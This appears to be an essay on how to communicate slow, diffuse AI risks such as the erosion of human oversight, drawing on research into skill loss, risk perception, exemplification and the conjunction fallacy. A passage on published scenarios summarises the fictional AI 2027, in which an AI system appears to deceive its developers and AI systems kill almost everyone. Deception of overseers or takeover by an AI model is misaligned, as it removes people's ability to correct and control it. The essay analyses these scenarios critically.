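The better the checker, the less additional human skill helps while it works, so the organisation lets more of that skill go. An organisation that tested its staff only with the checker running would see its results improve and overlook that its staff had become worse at catching errors without it. Letting skill go can still be reasonable. Over a long run of working and broken periods, the organisation with the best checker missed 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. But that average is a poor guide if the errors during a failure matter most.

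These results come from a model, not from measurements of real organisations, but some regulators already act on the same concern. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Rules like these also require someone to keep count. Gan and Gan note that the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

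A small test can miss a large decline. With 100 planted errors and 100 correct cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of *d′* at about 0.25, so the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35. If staff went from catching 50% of errors to catching 25%, at the same false-alarm rate, the tests would only just show a clear change. An organisation would need more cases, or several years of results, to detect a slower decline.

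Planted errors also measure only how well people catch the kinds of error the tester thought of. A commenter on the essay pointed out that oversight can fail for institutional reasons too. A reviewer may notice a fault but keep quiet because reporting it would make the company liable, or may report it to a manager who takes months to respond. A better test would therefore continue until someone corrected the planted error, and record how long that took.

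### The lake that stopped freezing

A falling *d′* is unlikely to get much news coverage. Climate researchers have had a similar problem with average temperatures. One of their solutions began when Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, found that residents missed skating on Lake Carnegie, which now rarely freezes hard enough, but didn't necessarily connect this with climate change.

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether such a yes-or-no fact makes a gradual trend more striking. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. According to their own account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers generated the two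 data sets to correlate equally strongly with time.

People who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town higher than people who saw the temperatures. Across the main experiments, with 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the average ratings as 7.5 out of 10 for the lake data and 6.6 for the temperatures. Data from real lakes produced a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7. The environmental news site Grist reports that the effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, so it did not arise simply because people missed the upward slope.

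One likely reason is that when a lake no longer freezes, people can no longer do something they used to do. Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, argues in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* that crossing such a threshold feels more personal than seeing a line rise.

The other reason is that the yes-or-no format led even more people to mistake a gradual change for a sudden one. In a follow-up with 398 participants, the researchers asked whether people saw a point at which the pattern clearly changed. SciComm Bites reports that 73% of those who saw the lake data said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw an ordinary temperature graph. The researchers call this sudden shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual. In both groups, people who saw such a point rated the impact of climate change higher.

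Some of the sharper change can be real. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter average is below −1 °C, and individual winters typically differ from the long-run average by 1.5 °C. As the long-run average rises from −4 °C to 1 °C in steps of one degree, the chance of ice falls from 98% to 91%, 75%, 50%, 25% and then 9%. Skaters lose about 7 winters in 100 to the first degree of warming and 25 to the third, a difference that doesn't show on a temperature graph. But the lake still doesn't switch from freezing to not freezing in any particular year, and a viewer who picks one out is mistaking a run of warm winters for a turning point.

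Dubey told Grist that the researchers weren't "hoodwinking people", because both charts show the same trend. This defense covers the data but not every conclusion viewers draw from them. Jennifer Marlon of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication thinks such charts could convey urgency, but told Grist they usually lose some of the data's complexity. The experiments also measured how serious people thought the impact was, not what they did about it.

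### A week without AI

An equivalent question for a benefits agency might be whether it could still do its job for a week without AI. RAND's researchers similarly recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

Suppose the agency switches its AI off for one week each year. It passes if its staff decide at least 80% as many claims as in a normal week, without letting through too many planted errors. In this invented example, the errors stay within the limit but the staff get slower:

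| Year | Claims decided without AI, compared with a normal week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | Pass |
| 2 | 93% | Pass |
| 3 | 90% | Pass |
| 4 | 87% | Pass |
| 5 | 84% | Pass |
| 6 | 81% | Pass |
| 7 | 78% | Fail |
| 8 | 75% | Fail |

A reporter could write about the failure in year 7 because it has a date, a place and an agency that has to explain it. But it has the same fault as the lake data, because readers would ask what went wrong that year, and the new director might lose their job over it, even though the agency lost the same three percentage points it lost every year.

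The date of the first failure also depends on where the agency sets the pass mark. It would be year 4 with a mark of 90% and year 10 with a mark of 70%. Anyone who could set the mark after seeing the figures could choose which government would be in office when the agency first failed. If illness and other chance events typically move the result by three points, the agency has about a 37% chance of failing in year 6 and a 25% chance of passing in year 7. It could therefore fail one year and pass the next without having improved.

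A government could reduce these problems by publishing the percentage next to the result and setting the pass mark before the first test. The mark should be based on something that matters outside the test, such as the number of claims the agency must process to pay people by the legal deadline. An agency that fell below the mark would then pay people late, just as the third replacement on the committee transferred the power to decide.

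Testing many agencies would also help. A report that 52 of 60 agencies passed last year and 47 passed this year describes a gradual change fairly, and each failure is still a concrete local story. The number can also rise again if agencies retrain their staff.

Agencies could still cheat, for example by borrowing experienced staff for the week. A week may also be too short a test. Gan and Gan describe an organisation that loses 10% of its checking ability each period and whose new training doesn't help until the fourth period after its AI fails. It needs about 37% more ability at the start than the task requires (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37), or it will fall short before help arrives. The requirement is smaller if staff regain skills by doing the work themselves. The test also measures only whether people could take the work back. Citizens could still lose their influence over policy, even if an agency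 could manage for a year without AI.

### What political scientists learned from measuring democracy

Political scientists at the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, have measured a slow institutional change for years. They ask experts to score specific features of a country's politics, such as violence at elections, and combine the scores into indices from 0 to 1. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,200 experts have contributed, and the data cover 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025.

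The indices have a long baseline and can move in both directions. In 2005, the project counted 27 countries becoming more democratic and 12 becoming less so. In 2025, it counted 18 and 44. But the size of the decline depends on how the researchers average the countries in the Liberal Democracy Index, which covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the government:

| How countries count | Peak | Decline from peak to 2025 |
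|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | More than 36% |

An index of human oversight would involve the same choice, since a small licensing office and a national tax authority could count equally or by how many people they serve. The average that counts countries equally peaked in 2012, but its decline has been statistically significant only since 2020. If oversight of AI declined as slowly, it might also take eight years to confirm, and an institution can lose a lot of skilled staff in that time.

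The experts' scores are also disputed. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) checked whether the global decline also appears in facts that require little judgement, using data that mostly end in 2020 or 2021. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and leaders were no more likely to evade term limits. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer journalists were killed for doing their jobs. Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become harsher because the media report more on democratic decline. If so, the availability heuristic would have distorted the scores, which people need because memorable cases mislead them.

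Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, defend V-Dem. They argue that when an expert scores one narrow feature on a scale with defined levels, general pessimism has less room to affect the score. Their statistical model gives less weight to experts whose scores conflict with other experts' scores, and its estimates are more uncertain when experts disagree. They concede that the model probably couldn't correct the scores if every expert on a country became stricter at once.

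They also argue that the supposedly objective facts involve hidden judgements and miss the way elected leaders now tend to weaken democracy, by gradually undermining courts, the press and civil liberties while elections continue. Counts of votes and lawsuits could miss gradual disempowerment for the same reason. The academic network Democratic Erosion (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off because judgements are more open to bias, while objective data may leave out whatever is hard to measure. Records of individual events show how a decline happens in practice but are hard to combine into a score for comparing countries.

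V-Dem researchers later tested for the bias directly. In a survey of 334 of the project's experts, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, found that 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half of the experts about this global trend before asking about the country they knew best, and the other half afterwards. They also asked about trends in the quality of that country's restaurants. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the averages were:

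| | Asked about the country first | Asked about the world first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in the country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in the country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about the state of the world made the experts gloomier about restaurants but had no clear effect on their view of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can separate global from local trends when they judge their own subject. But the effect on restaurants lies well inside the confidence interval for the effect on democracy, so the two effects could be equally large. Changing the order of two questions also can't undo the effect of years of reading the news. Little and Meng acknowledge in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they never tested directly for bias among the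 experts.

V-Dem has also tried to widen its experts' frame of reference. Since 2020, it has asked new experts who score recent years to score selected dates going back to 1900 as well. An index of human oversight could go further, because agencies keep their files. Raters could score how carefully officials had examined a case without knowing whether the file came from 2026 or 2036, so neither a shifting baseline nor the latest headlines could easily affect the comparison. Planted-error tests, by contrast, have to be run at the time, because nobody can test the reviewers of 2026 once they have retired.

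## Cases and scenarios as a way to make diffuse risks concrete

A yearly test might show that officials are checking AI decisions less carefully, but most people who read the result will soon forget it. They are more likely to remember a vivid example, such as a family that lost its benefits because an official approved an AI system's mistake. When a harm hasn't happened yet, writers can invent a scenario instead. Cases and scenarios make a diffuse risk easier to think about, but they can also mislead readers about how common or likely it is.

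### Cases in the news

In *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior* (2020), the communication researcher Dolf Zillmann argues that people easily remember dangerous incidents, especially upsetting ones. These memories come back whenever people judge the danger, and tend to outweigh abstract figures that are usually more reliable.

Zillmann and Rhonda Gibson had tested this with a magazine-style report on carjacking. In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), they varied how extreme the cases in the report were and whether its general figures were precise or vague. Readers who saw cases of people dying greatly overestimated how often carjackings kill. Readers of the most extreme version also considered carjacking a more serious national problem, and precise figures did not weaken this effect. Yet they found their version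 about as accurate as other readers found the milder ones.

Cases are less likely to mislead when they reflect how common a problem is. In *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996), Zillmann, Gibson and two colleagues gave people different versions of a report about the minority of American family farms that were failing. Readers whose version described failing and successful farms in their true proportions gave the most accurate estimates of how many farms were failing. Readers whose version described only failing farms gave the least accurate estimates, although the report also contained general information that could have corrected them. The difference persisted one or two weeks later.

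Emotion and pictures also affect how people judge a problem. *Effects of Victim Exemplification in Television News on Viewer Perception* (1996) compared news stories about food poisoning and gun violence that showed distressed victims, calm victims or none. The distressed victims made the problems seem more severe. Kinnally, Burkett and colleagues (2014), in *Exemplars Can Affect Readers' Judgment About News Story*, found that a photograph in a story about hunger in Florida could mislead readers about the facts. A pie chart of the actual figures corrected only some of the error.

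On average, cases make messages modestly more persuasive. Bigsby and Bigman combined 26 results from 5,480 people and found an effect size of 0.26 compared with messages without cases. They also note criticism that many of the theory's other predictions lack evidence.

Figures sometimes influence people more than a case does. Worrell (2006), in *Exemplification of Health Messages in the Media*, describes a 1997 study in which figures had more influence on people judging which car to buy, perhaps because the figures were directly useful to them. Worrell expected a similar result for news about smoking and anxiety when readers cared about the issue and the information was useful. Instead, the cases clearly influenced those readers but had no clear effect when only one of the two conditions held. This pattern gives writers little guidance.

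These findings seem to conflict with Pachur's reanalysis, which found little sign that dramatic news raises people's estimates of how often something kills. But the readers in Zillmann's experiments had just read one report on a subject they probably knew little about, whereas most people have years of other information about heart disease. Few readers know much about how AI could weaken human influence, so one striking case could strongly affect their judgment.

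### What people remember the next day

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, compared how long cases and figures influence people. They told 984 participants about imaginary products and asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. Without further information, the right answer was 50%. For one product, participants also received a statistic summarising many reviews, and for another they read a story about a single review. The table shows how far each moved their answers from 50%, in percentage points:

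| | Immediately | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20 | 5 |
| Story | 18 | 12 |

The story initially had slightly less influence than the statistic, but a day later it had 2.4 times as much. The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that statistics lost 73% of their influence in a day, while stories lost 32%.

People forget figures faster than cases, so a case can gain relative influence without becoming more persuasive. This may settle a disagreement about Zillmann's theory, which expects the relative influence of cases to grow over time. Worrell points to experiments in which their effect only stayed the same.

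Putting the correct figure next to an extreme case is only a partial remedy. Readers may weigh both while reading the article, but the next day they will mostly remember the case. Graeber and colleagues found that people remembered a statistic better when it came with context, and that stories lost their advantage when people read many similar ones. A report with twenty nearly identical accounts of wrongly refused benefits may therefore be less memorable than a report with one.

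### Why detail makes a scenario seem likelier

A scenario needs several things to happen, and each additional requirement makes the whole less probable. Consider this story of gradual disempowerment:

1. AI systems learn to do most paid work more cheaply than people.
2. Employers replace most of their staff.
3. Governments come to depend on AI companies for revenue.
4. The companies use this dependence to win weaker rules.
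5. Voters fail to restore the rules.
6. People lose any realistic means of taking control back.

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who finds every step plausible may think the ending is about 80% likely.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that people make this kind of mistake in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols,

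P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

which can never exceed P(A).

Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Another experiment avoided this problem by showing each person only one description. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second. Adding an invasion made the forecast less probable, but it gave the analysts a reason for the break.

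Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine watching either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford win. People who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than people who imagined a Ford victory did. An experiment about a college football team's next season gave a similar result.

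Imagining an event may not make it seem more likely if the event is hard to imagine. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a fictitious disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle pain, but less likely when they were harder to imagine, such as a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver. A writer who asks people to picture "the erosion of human agency" could therefore make them worry less about it.

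People can also be influenced by a story they know is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had rated an imaginary company positively. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story that supported it. Some then learned that the information was about a different company. The recommendation alone still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point, and the recommendation with a story moved them by 4.2 points.

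The difference persisted when participants knew from the start that the information was irrelevant. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them. But when Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with more neutral ones, the extra effect disappeared. Describing a scenario's events in neutral language may therefore prevent false impressions better than calling the scenario fictional.

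### Published AI scenarios

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a 2040 scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Criminals take over smart fridges and mirrors, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

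The story shows why lost trust could be dangerous. Years of fake videos have left people unable to agree on what is true, so they can't cooperate after the blackout. Some of the background is real, including the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and research into whether AI could help people create chemicals similar to the nerve agent VX, both of which Kasirzadeh cites. But the figures for jobs and wealth, the cyberattack and the order of events are invented. Kasirzadeh calls the story a thought experiment, but a reader who remembers the 40% figure may forget that nobody measured it.

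The blackout also ends the scenario suddenly, although the risk it illustrates is diffuse. Readers will probably remember the blackout better than the years of decline that made it so destructive, and may conclude that the main remedy is to protect power stations.

The exact story is much less likely than the danger it illustrates. Suppose each of the six conditions in MISTER has an independent 80% chance of arising by 2040. The chance that all six arise is again 26%, but the chance that at least four do is 90%:

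15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.90.

These chances are invented, and the conditions would probably influence one another. But if four of them were enough to make society fragile, a critic could show that the full scenario was improbable, or a supporter could find every detail plausible, without showing much about how likely the risk is.

Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative process includes temporary recoveries, but the story contains none. New jobs fail to appear, and corporate resistance to taxes undermines plans for a basic income. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička makes a similar complaint about other gradual scenarios. In one of them, published in 2025, Krook predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy, during which people hand decisions to AI systems and never challenge them.

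Stories of gradual disempowerment often lack a central event. Sahoo's 2049 scenario has a memorable image of representatives who approve whatever the algorithms recommend, but its rates of decline are assumptions. Christiano's example of a police force that lowers complaints by hiding its failures is also invented, but it shows one mechanism in one institution, so readers must accept fewer assumptions. It also resembles familiar problems that don't involve AI, such as schools that teach to the test.

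The best-known scenario of a sudden AI risk is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. A committee has to decide whether to keep using a system that appears to be deceiving the company. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

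*AI 2027* specifies the timing, the people in charge and the decision, which are all hard to identify in a gradual story. It draws on published forecasts of computing power and AI progress, but the company, the committee and the attack are invented. The date in the title caused confusion, and someone who knew only the title might reasonably have taken it as a prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such powerful AI, but that their median estimates were further out.

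Jedlička thinks a scenario of this kind may be more realistic than the gradual ones in that it shows countries adopting AI differently and coming into conflict. The second ending also shows readers what people could do to avoid disaster. A gradual scenario could include such a choice, but it would have to show many people making smaller choices over several years.

### Messages that make people want to act

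Groups that campaign on AI risk have to decide which of these stories to tell. The Seismic Foundation and its partners tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the results. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

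Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Participants saw each message about three times on average. A message scored zero if people picked it as most likely and least likely equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, while people more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

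One message written as a personal story did badly. Its speaker described AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The message pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have scored about zero. A vivid personal story apparently doesn't always work as well as a plain statement about jobs.

None of the six themes was about people gradually losing influence over institutions. Inequality probably came closest, and jobs would be part of most such stories. The results suggest that a campaign against gradual disempowerment should start with work, but nobody tested whether people would follow the argument from their own jobs to the government's dependence on them. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

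The test also can't show that any message raised concern. Participants compared messages with one another, so some would have scored well even if all 18 had left people less worried than before. And people who say a message would make them sign a petition may not actually sign one.

A message that raises concern may not improve people's understanding of the risk. This limitation also applies to Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which did measure concern. If people already overestimate a danger, a message that worries them more will probably make their estimates less accurate. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that stories about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are. It still recommends vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be", because such stories make AI a more important issue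 to the public.

The paper expresses hope that pressure over such cases will lead to independent audits and safety tests, which could also help with less visible risks. But it warns that governments might stop at symbolic measures such as age limits for chatbots, which would address the memorable case without slowing the loss of oversight in banks and ministries.

### Working rules

Writers can reduce these distortions by choosing typical cases instead of extreme ones. Someone writing about refused benefits could list all the known cases, sort them by severity and describe one from the middle. Writers could also show harmful and harmless cases in their true proportions, as the farm report did, but this is impractical for rare harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, so a proportional set would need about 1,300 conversations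 to include one such case.

A case should appear alongside the rate, expressed as a count of people. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 experiments, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, only 25% made this mistake.

A count also prevents misunderstandings about relative risk. If an article says that AI doubles the rate of some error, readers need to know whether it rose from 1 to 2 in 1,000 or from 200 to 400 in 1,000. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study of a real story on the BBC's website, found that readers who saw only the relative risk were right on average about the actual risk. It warns that this depends on readers having an unbiased idea of the original rate, which they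 are unlikely to have for most AI harms. Since people forget bare figures quickly, a writer could make the figure part of the case, such as by saying that a patient was one of the six in every 100 affected.

A scenario should include at least one path on which the trend reverses. Carroll's participants expected whichever outcome they had imagined, so readers who picture only decline will probably expect decline. A second version of the scenario about the hypothetical country that came to depend on four AI companies could begin in the eighth year, when one company threatens to leave. In this version, the government has already agreed a common tax rate with its neighbours, so it can refuse the company's demands, and residents still have a year to object to new data centres. The writer should also explain what made the tax agreement possible, because without an explanation this ending would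 be as arbitrary as the original.

Writers should label invented people, dates and figures where they appear, not only in a preface. The results of Musolff and colleagues suggest describing them in neutral language too. This may make the story less moving, so campaigners who only want attention have a reason to ignore the advice. Writers can sometimes replace an invented detail with a real measurement, such as the record of whether a lake froze each winter.

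Someone should test whether readers' estimates move towards the data. Most message tests on AI risk have instead measured how worried, persuaded or willing to act people are.

### A misleading account, rewritten

The following invented passage uses the Polish study of doctors who had got used to AI in colonoscopies:

> Helen died of bowel cancer at 54. Two years earlier, her doctor had the growth in plain view but missed it because he was relying on AI to spot it. Studies show that AI has already reduced doctors' ability to find dangerous growths by a fifth. Soon nobody will be able to catch AI's mistakes.

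Helen's death is an extreme outcome, and nothing tells the reader that she is fictional. The "fifth" comes from a real drop in detection, but the passage hides how many patients that is and treats AI as the proven cause. "Studies" refers to a single study, and the last sentence presents a guess as a fact. A version that follows the rules could read:

At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28 of every 100 patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22 of every 100 afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the difference. If the doctors did lose skill, one of them might miss a small growth in a 60-year-old patient that he would once have noticed. The growth would probably never become cancer, and another doctor might find it at a later examination, but neither the patient nor the doctor who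 missed it would know that anything had gone wrong. A trial in Norway found no significant loss of skill when 13 doctors stopped using AI, though it was too small to rule one out. Clinics could check for such a loss by having their doctors regularly work without AI and comparing the results over several years.

The second version is longer and less alarming, and some newspapers would prefer the first. But only the second includes the memorable point that nobody involved would notice the harm.

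To test the two versions, researchers could ask readers how many fewer patients in every 100 the Polish doctors found an adenoma in after the change. The best estimate is six, but any answer from about two to ten fits the data. These are invented results for the share of readers whose answers fit:

| | Immediately | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 35% | 35% |
| First version | 15% | 15% |
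| Second version | 70% | 50% |

Here the first version left readers worse informed than if they had read no article, while the second helped even after some readers had forgotten the figures. Averages could hide this, because if one reader answered 0 and another answered 12, their average would be right even though both were wrong.

No such figure exists for the chance that people will lose their influence over the state. Researchers could still check whether a scenario has led readers into the same mistake as the analysts at the forecasting conference. After reading the story, a randomly chosen half of the readers would estimate the chance of events happening exactly as described. The rest would estimate the chance that people will permanently lose their influence by any route. The second chance must be higher, because it covers the story and every other route to the same outcome. If the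 first group's average estimate is higher, the details have made the story more convincing than it should be.
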